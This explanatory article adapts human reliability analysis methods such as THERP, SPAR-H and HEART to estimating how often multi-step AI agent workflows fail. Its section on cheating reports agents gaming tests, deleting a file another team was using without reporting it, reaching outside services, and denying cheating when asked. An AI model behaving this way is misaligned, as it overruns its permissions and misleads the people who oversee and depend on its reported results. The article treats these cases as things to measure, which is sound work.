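# Estimating the failure probability of multi-step AI agent tasks with human reliability analysis

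## What is human reliability analysis, and what would it mean to apply it to an AI agent?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying the errors people can make in a task and estimating their probability. Engineers developed it for nuclear weapons work and then for nuclear power, and safety analysts have since applied it to air traffic control and the oil industry. An analyst divides a task into steps, estimates an error rate for each one, adjusts those rates for working conditions and for how one step affects another, and combines them into a probability that the whole task fails.

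People who run AI agents face a similar problem. An agent is a language model, together with the software that runs it, carrying out a task through a series of actions and observations. Suppose an operator has measured how often an agent succeeds at single steps, such as finding a file or filling in a form, and wants to know how often a workflow of dozens of such steps will fail.

The simplest estimate assumes that the agent succeeds at each step with the same probability $p$ and that all $n$ steps have to succeed. The agent then completes the workflow with probability $p^n$. At 95% per step over 20 steps, that is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so the agent would fail nearly two times in three. To complete the same workflow 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% per step.

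This formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another, and that a failed step is never corrected. If the steps differ in difficulty, one can multiply their separate success rates instead of raising a single rate to a power. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses this product for workflows in which each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. The independent-step prediction is the product of the success rates of all the required stages, where a stage is any part of the task with its own test of success.

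The other two assumptions cause more trouble. Suppose half of the incoming jobs are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 91%. The average is still 95%, but the agent now completes about 82% of the easy jobs and 15% of the hard ones, or roughly 48% overall instead of 36%. Whole-task success rises because more of the failures fall in the same jobs. Errors that damage later work have the opposite effect. If the operator tested every step from a clean start, but in a real run a slightly wrong note from step 3 misleads the agent at step 12, the true success rate will fall below the prediction. An agent that catches and repairs half of its errors has an effective success rate of 97.5% per step, or about 60% over 20 steps. A measured 95% per step is therefore compatible with very different workflows, and much of HRA consists of tools for distinguishing them.

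### From weapons to reactors

Alan Swain, a human factors specialist at the US nuclear weapons contractor Sandia, developed the first formal HRA method. He presented it at a symposium in 1962 as the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP (Boring, 2012, *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*). The following year, he set out its five steps in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963): define the system failure of interest, list the human operations that affect it, predict an error rate for each operation, determine how those errors affect the system, and recommend changes until the failure rate is acceptable. Swain remarked that engineers already followed the same steps in ordinary reliability studies, with hardware in place of humans.

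Swain drew his error rates from an American Institute for Research data bank, which split each action into inputs, mental processing and outputs, and gave every feature of an action its own probability of causing no error. For reading a label with one or two clear words at least a fifth of an inch high, the three probabilities were 0.9999, 0.9999 and 0.9997, which multiply to about 0.9995. For a label with six to eleven potentially ambiguous words an eighth of an inch high, the product was about 0.9976, which implies nearly five times as many reading errors. The underlying figures came from laboratory experiments, and the data bank scaled the error rates down to about 0.008 of their original size to represent work in the field. Forecasts based on these figures therefore depend on a very large correction, and Swain conceded that predicting behavior in numbers was "an art as well as a science".

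The method reached nuclear power through the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400. The US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probabilities and consequences of a major reactor accident. According to Nuclear News (2021), he proposed to calculate and combine the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls the study the first large-scale application of fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes, and event trees, which follow an accident forward through the ways it could unfold.

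Those trees had to cover operators as well as pumps and valves, and analysts used THERP for the operators. Bedford and Cooke (2001), in *Human reliability*, date the first human reliability assessment to this study, though Swain's monograph mentions that Sandia had applied the general procedure to a nuclear weapon system around 1953. Swain and Guttmann (1980) expanded the WASH-1400 analysis in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. By then the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 had made operator error a pressing subject, and the final handbook of 1983 became central to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) safety work. In *The Diamond Anniversary of THERP*, Boring notes that analysts still benchmark new HRA methods against THERP, and cites a review that lists 39 distinct methods.

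### What the method adds to the multiplication

The basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), which Bedford and Cooke define as the probability that an error occurs when a person carries out a given task. Boring puts the usual values for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A human failure event is a larger unit, the human contribution to a model of how a whole plant can fail. It marks a point in the accident sequence where the operators either take the required action or do not. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a 2022 method, includes a worked example in which the operators fail to start a backup form of reactor cooling. Missing the alarm, misreading the situation or turning the wrong switch could each produce this event.

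Under Swain's definition, a person errs by skipping a step, doing it wrongly, adding a step that does not belong, working out of order or finishing too late, but only if the lapse could reduce the system's chance of meeting its goal. An agent that opens the wrong file, notices and opens the right one has wasted a little time, but whether it has failed depends on what the operator decided before the run to count as failure.

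THERP already contained the features that distinguish HRA from the $p^n$ calculation. The analyst first lists the steps and how they can fail. The analyst then gives each step a nominal HEP and adjusts it for performance shaping factors (PSFs), conditions such as available time or interface quality that raise or lower the error probability. Sandia's specialists estimated that poorly designed equipment could often multiply error rates by ten or more, while poor motivation and training ordinarily raised them by no more than a factor of five. The analyst also adjusts for dependence, where the result of one step changes the probability of success at another. Finally, the analyst accounts for recovery, the chance that someone detects and corrects an error before it makes the task fail.

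Early HRA treated humans like any other component in the system, according to Simon French of Manchester Business School. Later methods put more weight on what the operator perceives and thinks. In ATHEANA, which the NRC published in 2000, the analyst examines the context of an error and looks for errors of commission, where an operator does something harmful instead of leaving something out. IDHEAS-ECA describes an action through five mental and team functions (detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams) and 20 factors that influence them. The generations overlap, though. Boring points out that the THERP handbook already discussed cognition, context and errors of commission, and that analysts use THERP widely while some newer methods go unused.

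### What carries over to agents

Swain extended reliability analysis from hardware to humans by substituting one for the other, and one can try substituting agents for humans in the same way. Much of the method still applies. Agents, like humans, skip steps, do them wrongly and do them out of order. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classifies agent failures by type, workflow stage and the capability involved. Its examples include misunderstood goals, incomplete plans and wrong tool choices, which fit well with the functions in IDHEAS-ECA. The list of PSFs needs to be shortened, because the NRC's list includes heat, humidity and resistance to physical movement, which don't affect a language model. The quality of instructions and tools clearly still matters.

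The largest difference is that an agent's operator can restart it from the same saved state thousands of times and count the failures. HRA analysts have never had this much data, because serious events at nuclear plants are rare and errors at a rate of 1 in 10,000 rarely appear in a study of a few dozen people. They have relied on expert judgment instead. Swain regretted this late in life, and told Boring that he had expected far more hard data to replace his tables, which were "not written in stone".

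Counting requires a fair number of runs, because the effect of a small error in $p$ grows with the length of the task. If an operator measures 95% from 100 trials, the predicted chance of completing a 20-step task ranges from 23% to 56% within one standard error. With 1,000 trials, the range narrows to between 31% and 41%. These trials are cheap compared with those in a reactor simulator, provided that the operator can reset the agent's environment, which isn't possible if the agent has, for example, emailed a real customer.

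A measured error rate also applies only to the tasks it was measured on. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds that an agent reliable at open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service, and vice versa. Swain had the same worry about university experiments, where error rates were often at least a hundred times higher than in operational work. For agents, it is hard to predict whether they will fail more often in tests or in use.

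Error rates measured for an AI agent may not stay accurate for long. In *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) observe that analysts still cite THERP's figures from 1983, but warn that an AI system that learns and changes will quickly make any analysis of its behavior out of date. Language models usually change by being replaced, as developers release new ones within months. A new prompt or a change to the harness (the software around the model that builds its context and calls its tools) can also shift the error rates. The breakdown of a task into stages may well remain usable across several models, but the operator has to measure the error rates again.

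Copies of one model also share their weaknesses. Human operators differ in training, experience and how well they slept, and an HEP averages over these differences. In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, a study of automated driving, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) expect no variation between the vehicles of one fleet. This uniformity makes measurement easier, because results from one copy hold for the rest, but it also makes redundancy less useful. When only one of two parallel branches has to succeed, *Toward Reliable Design* gives the pair a reliability of $1-(1-\rho_1)(1-\rho_2)$, so two agents that are each 95% reliable reach 99.75% together. If both run the same model and fail on the same inputs, the pair's reliability stays at 95%.

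HRA also needs someone who can list the ways a task might go wrong. It is part of probabilistic risk assessment, which models how complex systems fail, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that the classical form fits language models poorly. In open-ended settings, the models can fail in ways that hide the error, and nobody can readily inspect how they reached a decision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adds that AI lacks the historical failure data these assessments usually rely on, and its framework produces bands of risk instead of point probabilities. But that paper is about harm to society at large. An operator with one defined workflow and a reliable test of the final result is much better placed, because they can count even the failures that nobody foresaw.

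### Language models as analysts, and as the thing analyzed

Most published work that combines HRA with language models uses the models to help human analysts, rather than applying HRA to the models. *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which four model-driven agents break a case down into its tasks, context, cognitive demands and time limits. A further stage proposes the attributes needed to look up a base HEP in IDHEAS-DATA, the human error data that the NRC gathered through an extensive literature review, and a human expert accepts or corrects the proposal. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, had Claude Opus 4.1, a model since superseded, write a full IDHEAS-ECA analysis for two experts to review. The model showed substantial domain knowledge. In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported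 Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) lists typical faults of such assistants, including inventing details of the plant and assuming that a procedure contains a step the model has never seen. He proposes using approved sources and small outputs that a reviewer can check, but does not estimate how often the faults occur.

*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to simulate the operators. Three agents with different ranks replay the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. For Three Mile Island, the simulated crew's decision delay was 134.8 minutes, compared with 138 in the real accident. This match is less impressive than it looks because the simulation covered only about 150 minutes and a hidden moderator steered the agents whenever their behavior became historically implausible, for instance when they recovered too well. The simulation is meant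 to study the reliability of human crews, and it gives no error rate for a model doing its own work.

Applying HRA to the model is a separate task, and little research has been done on it. Skogstad and colleagues raised the idea that analysts might one day treat an AI system more like a person than like software, but added that this "seems like science fiction at the moment". As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used an HRA method to assign error probabilities to a language-model agent and then checked the forecast against the agent's actual record.

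The closest attempts don't provide numbers. *AI Agents and Human Performance*, an article from the consultancy Human Reliability, adds AI failure modes such as hallucination and miscalculation to SHERPA, an established method for predicting errors. Correa-Jullian and colleagues look for a counterpart to each human PSF in an automated driving system. Attention becomes the allocation of computing resources, fatigue and alertness become the state of sensors, memory and processing capacity, and experience becomes "system maturity", which covers the data the system has met and how it performed in testing. They attach no multipliers to these factors, so the list could help an operator decide what to record about each run, but not how much a bad value should raise the predicted failure rate.

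## How is a long task broken into steps that can fail?

An analyst using THERP does most of the work before assigning any probabilities. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) has the analyst visit the plant and talk through the procedure with an operator, asking questions until the analyst could more or less perform it alone. The analyst then divides each task into single actions and enters them in a table. Each row lists the equipment, the reading or switch position that shows the operator whether the action worked, and the likely errors.

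These are either errors of omission (leaving the action out) or errors of commission, such as choosing the wrong switch, turning it the wrong way or misreading a gauge. The errors included in the table depend on the equipment and its location. In Bell and Swain's example, a reactor is slowly losing coolant, and an operator has to close four dampers in the ventilation room. The switches are among dozens of similar ones, with nothing on the wall to show where to look, so the table includes a selection error for each switch. It lists forgetting only once for all four because they belong to the same step of the written procedure. A valve that stands alone in a stairwell has no selection error. The table lists 27 possible errors for the control room crew and three for a colleague working elsewhere in the plant. The analyst adds a fourth error for that colleague outside the table, because the senior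 operator may forget to order the work.

The analyst uses the table to build an event tree for calculating the probability of failure. Each possible error becomes a fork, with success on the left and failure on the right, and the probability at each fork is conditional on the outcomes above it. At first, the analyst follows only the branch on which everything goes right. A branch ends at any error that meets the definition of system failure, and the analyst considers possible recovery later.

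Suppose an agent has to change a customer's address. It must find the customer's record, enter the new address and send a confirmation. It opens the wrong record 2% of the time. When it opens the right record, it enters the address incorrectly 3% of the time. When it then enters the address correctly, it fails to send the confirmation 5% of the time.

| Path through the tree | Calculation | Probability |
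|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Right record, wrong address | 0.98 × 0.03 | 2.9% |
| Right record and address, no confirmation | 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.05 | 4.8% |
| Everything correct | 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 | 90.3% |

The probabilities of the three failure paths add up to 9.7%. Adding the three error rates gives 10%, which is close because the rates are small. If the company doesn't count a missing confirmation as a failure, the third fork disappears and the failure probability drops to 4.9%. In a nuclear plant, the engineers who model the whole system decide what counts as failure, and the human reliability analyst works from their definition.

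Even rare errors matter when the list of possible errors is long. If a task has 27 possible errors, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one is 2.7%. Bell and Swain therefore advise analysts to keep a doubtful error in the tree and test how much it changes the result, instead of leaving it out because it seems unlikely.

### What counts as a step for an agent?

The reactor operators have a written procedure with numbered steps, but an agent often has only a goal, and its log contains several kinds of unit that could be counted as steps.

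The obvious units to count as steps are tool calls (requests to run a program or service) and turns (rounds in which the model acts and receives a response). Neither tracks the amount of work very well. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu et al., 2026) points out that one shell command may modify hundreds of files, while locating a difficult bug can take many turns. A tool call can also be wrong without returning an error message. Tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, are useful for estimating cost and how much history the model has to handle, but a wordy model uses more of them for the same job. The time a skilled human would need makes very different tasks comparable, but two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in how many things have to go right.

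Peng and colleagues prefer to divide a task into stages, each defined by an acceptance condition. In a software task, the stages might be finding the bug, changing the data model, updating the interface that other programs use (the API) and passing the integration tests. A stage is the most useful unit for a reliability estimate because an operator can run it many times and count how often it passes.

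However, the count is only as reliable as the acceptance test. Peng and colleagues cite an audit of graded agent runs in which the auditing agent disagreed with hand-written tests 1.4% of the time, and with tests inherited from earlier code changes 32.4% of the time. If the 32.4% reflects mistakes in the inherited tests, an operator could not use those tests to distinguish a stage that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time. Software also has unusually good tests. For a stage such as "write a fair summary of the complaint", someone first has to decide what counts as passing.

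### How much work, and how deeply connected?

Two tasks with the same number of tool calls can be long in different ways. Peng and colleagues propose measuring work exposure, the number of required stages that can be checked separately, and dependency depth, the number of stages on the longest required chain. In their example, one hundred independent renames have a work exposure of 100 and a dependency depth of 1. A migration that changes a database schema, then the storage code, then the API and finally the client program scores 4 on both measures.

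If each stage has a 99% chance of success and steps are independent, the predicted chance of success is about 37% for the renames and 96% for the migration. This calculation uses work exposure but ignores depth, which affects how far to trust the answer. A badly chosen column type in the schema might pass the schema's own test and then break the API and the client, whereas a mistake in one rename leaves the other 99 intact.

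Even the renames may not be independent. An agent that does all hundred in one session can carry an early misunderstanding into later files. If it writes a single script for them, the renames will largely succeed or fail together, and $0.99^{100}$ would be much too low an estimate of the chance that all of them succeed. Bell and Swain handled a similar problem by counting forgetting once for all four dampers but counting selection errors separately. The number of chances to fail depends on the type of error as well as on the list of objects to change.

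Both measures also depend on who divides the task into stages. Another analyst might treat the storage code and API as one stage, which would reduce the migration's work exposure and depth to 3.

### The length of the task and the length of the run

A run can be long because the task needs many actions or because the agent keeps failing at one of them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by defining a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need to complete it. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website takes eight actions, including searching, filtering by price and checking out. An agent that takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one simple sub-task is still working on a short task.

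Long runs will tend to fail more often, partly because failing makes runs longer. An operator who estimates error rates from logs and counts every logged action as a required step will probably overestimate how much each additional required step raises the risk of failure.

The intrinsic horizon has its own drawbacks. Finding the minimum requires an expert demonstration, a solver or a formal description of the task, and the resulting numbers aren't very comparable across kinds of work. Wang and colleagues note that agents controlling simulated robots can break down after a handful of actions, while web agents handle a similar number.

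They also lengthen tasks deliberately, either by inserting necessary steps into an existing task, such as one or two extra permission checks in an operating system, or by joining several separate tasks into one. Joining tasks adds some coordination work. For example, a robot that stacks cubes and then aligns a sphere may have to check that it hasn't knocked the stack over. The combined task can therefore need more actions than the original tasks put together, and an operator who multiplies the success rates of the original tasks leaves out the checks between them.

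### When the agent chooses its own route

THERP relies heavily on instructions. Most of the errors that Bell and Swain consider arise when someone follows a written procedure, an oral order or standard shop practice. They allow for work without a specific procedure, but warn that analyzing it takes much more effort. They also seldom consider extraneous acts, operations outside the procedure. The analyst may record that an operator could choose the wrong switch, but usually doesn't predict which one or what would happen next. This gap is tolerable for a control panel, but it is much larger for an agent with access to a command line, which can delete a file that nobody thought to mention.

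Defining stages by their results helps. "The API tests pass" is a usable stage however the agent gets there, provided every reasonable route includes an API, which won't always be true. An agent may also complete the second stage in a valid way that doesn't fit the starting point for the third, because the tester built that starting point from a different solution. Peng and colleagues warn that the separate success rates may then describe stages that could never occur in the same run.

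If the agent commonly takes only a few routes, the operator can put the choice of route in the tree. Suppose the agent edits the existing code in 70% of runs and succeeds in 90% of those, and rewrites the module in the other 30% and succeeds in 60% of those. Its overall success rate is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.6$, or 81%. The operator can estimate these proportions from a few hundred runs. If almost every run takes a different route, a list of internal steps isn't much use, and the operator would do better to measure the success rate of the whole task or of a few large stages.

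### How finely should one split?

Suppose an agent passes a stage 95% of the time. An analyst who divides the stage into five parts and gives each part the same 95% success rate will predict a 77% success rate for the stage. This prediction is too low because the 95% was measured for the whole stage, not for each part.

The operator can remove this problem by measuring each part's success rate again. If the operator measures the rates in full runs, counting only runs in which the earlier parts succeeded, the five rates will multiply to 95% however the task is divided, and they will average about 99%. If the operator instead tests each part from a clean starting point, the product may differ from the real success rate, and the horizon residual expresses that difference.

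HRA analysts usually can't remeasure error rates because they take them from tables, and their methods assign probabilities to units of different sizes. THERP assigns them to subtasks such as operating one switch. SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), a simpler method derived from THERP, assigns one to a whole human failure event. For an action, it starts from a nominal error probability of 0.001 and multiplies it by ratings for eight working conditions. If an analyst applied that 0.001 separately to ten subtasks, the event would have a failure probability of about 1% instead of 0.1%.

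Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Simulated Human Error Probability and Its Application to Dynamic Human Failure Events*, tested ways to combine an analyst's subtask ratings into one SPAR-H event. They simulated 5,000 sets of conditions for each of several generic tasks and grouped the tasks in threes. In one illustration, the stress multipliers for the three tasks are 5, 1 and 5. The analyst could use the largest value or the median (both 5), the average (3.7) or the product (25). With the other conditions nominal, the event's error probability would be 0.5%, 0.37% or 2.5%, respectively. Across the simulation, the same subtask data gave "starkly different" results depending on the rule, and using the largest multiplier grossly overestimated the error probability. The median came closest to the distribution for single tasks, although that only shows agreement with SPAR-H's own scale. The simulation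 contained no observed errors, so it can't be used to determine which rule is right.

Bell and Swain leave the level of detail to the analyst, who need only be able to reconstruct the reasons for each estimate later. For agents, each stage should be large enough to have a test the operator trusts. Splitting a stage further helps show where failures arise, but doesn't by itself improve the forecast for the whole task. Peng and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with several reasonable ways of dividing the task and reporting the range if the results differ.

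### Failures that belong to no single step

Some runs fail even though the agent carries out every action as intended. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to "show churned users" from a database. It lists everyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days, but the organization defines churn differently, so the query runs correctly and returns the wrong people. In another example, an agent migrating a database drops the backup before it has finished transferring the data. THERP would class this as an error of sequence, but only by comparing it with a procedure that gave the right order, and in this case the agent wrote the procedure itself.

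Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 variants and Claude 4, models that newer ones have since replaced, and sorted the failures into seven categories:

- missing or mishandling a change in the environment
- misunderstanding the instruction
- making a false assumption
- planning badly
- building on earlier mistakes
- running into memory limits
- forgetting a constraint

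Planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks grew longer. A single run can fall into several failure categories, so the categories need further sorting before they can serve as separate branches of an event tree.

The labels are somewhat uncertain. A language model assigned them, and its agreement with human labels on a pilot set of 40 runs was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The human annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.61, which suggests that the boundaries between the categories are unclear.

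Nuclear analysts have long had trouble with the same kind of failure. Bell and Swain acknowledge that relatively little information existed on errors of interpretation and decision-making, and that most of the handbook's figures concern people following rules. Their coolant example assumes that the crew has diagnosed the accident correctly. The 1983 handbook, however, supplies separate models for the probability of a correct diagnosis, and an analyst can put that probability in a fork at the top of the tree.

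An agent's operator can do the same. In the address example, suppose the agent misreads the request 4% of the time and updates the billing address instead of the delivery address. The whole task's success rate becomes $0.96 \times 0.903$, or about 87%. The operator won't discover that 4% by testing the three steps separately, because an instruction such as "enter this delivery address" already specifies which address to change. For this reason, Peng and colleagues want benchmarks to test agents both with the stages spelled out and with only the final goal.

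A single fork at the top of the tree can't represent a constraint that the agent forgets halfway through. An agent told not to invent personal details might follow the rule in the first four forms it fills out and break it in the fifth. The operator would have to check the finished work against the constraint and count any violation as a failure of the whole run.

### Cheating

Bell and Swain exclude sabotage and other malevolent acts. They assume that everyone at the plant acts in what they believe to be the plant's best interests. An employee may still deliberately depart from a procedure, but only because they believe that another way is safer, cheaper or more efficient, or that the prescribed step is unnecessary.

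Agents sometimes depart from their instructions through reward hacking, which fits neither description neatly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, an agent might alter the program that scores its work or look up an answer it was supposed to derive. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) cites a study in which the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of such episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The agent is somewhat like the plant employee who thinks the official method is a waste of time, but its shortcut also defeats the test that should have caught it.

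How often agents cheat varies widely between models. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan counts crossing boundaries as cheating, as well as fooling a scorer. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

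In earlier tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the range was narrower. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, as 茄子 (2026) reported in *最新安全评估报告*. The institute cautioned that cheating doesn't imply a humanlike intention to deceive, but estimating failure probability doesn't require settling that question.

The analysis needs to count cheating separately from ordinary errors, because cheating can raise the measured success rate. Suppose an agent passes a stage's test in 95 of 100 trials but cheats in five of those passes. Its true success rate is 90%. Over 20 such stages, assuming they are independent, the predicted chance of completing the whole task would fall from 36% to 12%.

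Evidence suggests that whether agents cheat depends partly on what they have seen accepted, whereas even that correction assumes that cheating occurs at random. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Among agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before any teammate had submitted anything, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a different problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. These agents worked in teams that shared submissions, under a rule that practically invited shortcuts, so the percentages may not apply to a single agent in a company's workflow. But they show that one cheat can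 make others much more likely, which a fixed error rate per step can't represent.

Opportunity matters too. In one of the UK tests, a configuration mistake made the task impossible to complete normally. The model kept looking for a solution and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. Greater skill at the intended steps would not have prevented this.

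Cheating is also hard to count. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models in the UK tests would not admit to cheating when asked. The US standards agency NIST searched the transcripts of earlier evaluations with an automated tool and had people confirm each case, but warned that the tool could have missed some cases.

An event tree can account for cheating if each run has at least three possible endings: an honest success, a failure that the test detects, and a pass that the agent obtained by cheating. The operator can't use Gray Swan's figure for the model as the probability of the third, because those scenarios offer different temptations and not every attempt to cheat gets past a test. Efroni's benchmark plants shortcuts in ordinary terminal and coding tasks and uses software to detect when an agent takes one. An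 operator could measure cheating directly in a similar way, by leaving an answer file where the agent isn't supposed to look and counting the runs in which the agent opens it.

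## How do working conditions change the chance of error at each step?

An agent that enters 97% of addresses correctly when it reads them from a tidy form may do much worse when the source is a long email thread. HRA adjusts for such differences with performance shaping factors (PSFs), and SPAR-H uses eight of them.

### How SPAR-H works

The analyst first decides whether a human failure event involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all mental work, from interpreting a confusing set of alarms to simply deciding to act, and has a nominal HEP of 0.01. Action means carrying out the decision, such as pressing a button or turning a dial, and has a nominal HEP of 0.001. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, advise including both by default, because operators rarely act without some thought.

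The analyst then rates the eight factors. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, give these values for a reactor at power:

| Factor | Worse than nominal | Better than nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate: failure certain; barely adequate: 10 | Extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme: 5; high: 2 | None |
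| Complexity | High: 5; moderate: 2 | Obvious diagnosis: 0.1 (diagnosis only) |
| Experience and training | Low: 10 for diagnosis, 3 for action | High: 0.5 |
| Procedures | Not available: 50; incomplete: 20; poor: 5 | Written to aid diagnosis: 0.5 (diagnosis only) |
| Interface | Missing or misleading: 50; poor: 10 | Good: 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: failure certain; degraded: 5 | None |
| Work processes | Poor: 2 for diagnosis, 5 for action | Good: 0.8 for diagnosis, 0.5 for action |

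A nominal rating has a multiplier of 1. The analyst also uses 1 when there is too little information to judge a factor, or when the factor doesn't seem to be driving performance.

Suppose a crew faces a moderately complex problem with poor procedures, and everything else is nominal. The combined multiplier is 2 × 5, or 10, so the error probability is 0.1 for diagnosis and 0.01 for action. The probability of at least one error is 0.1 + 0.01 − (0.1 × 0.01), or about 11%.

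Under bad enough conditions, multiplication gives impossible answers. Misleading instruments (50) and a highly complex problem (5) have a combined multiplier of 250, which would raise the diagnosis HEP from 0.01 to 2.5. SPAR-H has an adjusted formula for such cases:

$$\text{HEP} = \frac{N \times \text{PSF}}{N \times (\text{PSF} - 1) + 1}$$

Here $N$ is the nominal HEP and PSF is the product of the multipliers. With $N = 0.01$ and a product of 250, the result is 2.5 / 3.49, or about 0.72.

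Whaley and colleagues reserve this formula for results that would otherwise exceed 1, so worse conditions can get a lower HEP. Incomplete procedures (20), high stress (2) and moderate complexity (2) multiply to 80, so ordinary multiplication gives a diagnosis HEP of 0.80. That is higher than the 0.72 for the much worse conditions above. Using the adjusted formula in both cases gives 0.45 and 0.72, which are at least in the right order.

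Whaley and colleagues also recommend a floor of 1 in 100,000 for any single HEP, because at that level causes outside the reliability model start to matter. They give the example of a man in his forties, who has roughly a one-in-a-million chance per hour of dying from a heart attack. For an agent, an outage at the model provider is a more likely outside cause. An operator who calculates a one-in-a-million failure rate for a stage has probably left such outages out.

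### The formula multiplies the odds of error

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Under the adjusted formula, the probability of success is

$$1 - \text{HEP} = \frac{1 - N}{N \times (\text{PSF} - 1) + 1}$$

Dividing the HEP by this expression cancels the denominators:

$$\frac{\text{HEP}}{1 - \text{HEP}} = \text{PSF} \times \frac{N}{1 - N}$$

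The combined multiplier therefore applies to the odds of error. In the example, the nominal odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 250 gives about 2.5 to 1, or a 72% probability of error.

For rare errors, multiplying the odds and multiplying the probability give nearly the same answer. A factor of 3 raises an error rate of 0.1% to about 0.3% either way. But agents often have much higher error rates. If a step fails 40% of the time, tripling the probability gives an impossible 120%, while tripling the odds gives a probability of 67%.

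The odds form also lets an operator estimate the multipliers from data by logistic regression, a standard statistical method that fits

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

In this equation, $p$ is the probability of failure, and each $x$ is 1 if a particular bad condition is present and 0 if it isn't. Each condition that is present multiplies the odds of failure by its $e^{\beta}$. Suppose an agent fails 50 of 1,000 runs with clear instructions and 150 of 1,000 with vague ones. The odds rise from 50/950 to 150/850, so the multiplier for vague instructions is about 3.4.

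Pooling easy and hard tasks makes the multiplier look too small. Suppose half the tasks normally fail 1% of the time and half fail 50% of the time, and a bad condition multiplies the odds of failure by 5 for every task. The failure rates become 4.8% and 83.3%. The average failure rate rises from 25.5% to 44.1%, which implies an odds multiplier of only 2.3. To avoid this, the operator can run the same tasks under both conditions and give each task its own $\beta_0$ in the regression.

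### HEART and partial effects

SPAR-H makes the analyst choose between a few fixed levels. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s, allows anything in between. The analyst picks a generic type of task with a nominal error probability, identifies the error-producing conditions, and judges what proportion of each condition's maximum effect applies:

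$$\text{HEP} = \text{nominal} \times \prod_i \left[(\text{effect}_i - 1) \times \text{proportion}_i + 1\right]$$

For example, restoring a system by following a procedure, with some checking, has a nominal error probability of 0.003. Inexperience can multiply that by up to 3. If the analyst judges that 40% of this effect applies, the multiplier is (3 − 1) × 0.4 + 1, or 1.8. Misjudging the risk can multiply it by up to 4, and if 80% of that effect applies, the multiplier is 3.4. The HEP is then 0.003 × 1.8 × 3.4, or about 0.018. With both conditions at full strength it would be 0.036, so the analyst's judgment of the proportions roughly halves the estimate.

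HEART multiplies probabilities instead of odds, and its conditions can only make performance worse. It scales each condition's effect by how strongly the condition applies, as a proportion of the worst case. An operator could do the same for agents, for instance by treating an instruction as half as vague as the worst one tested, but it would usually be better to test that instruction directly.

### Where the multipliers came from

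Most of SPAR-H's numbers come from THERP. The nominal HEP for action matches an estimate in WASH-1400 for operating a switch by mistake, and the nominal HEP for diagnosis is THERP's median for a control room crew with 30 minutes to diagnose a problem. The time multipliers come from the same THERP table, which puts the chance of a failed diagnosis at 0.1 after 20 minutes, 0.01 after 30 minutes and 0.001 after an hour. Dividing each by the 30-minute value gives multipliers of 10, 1 and 0.1.

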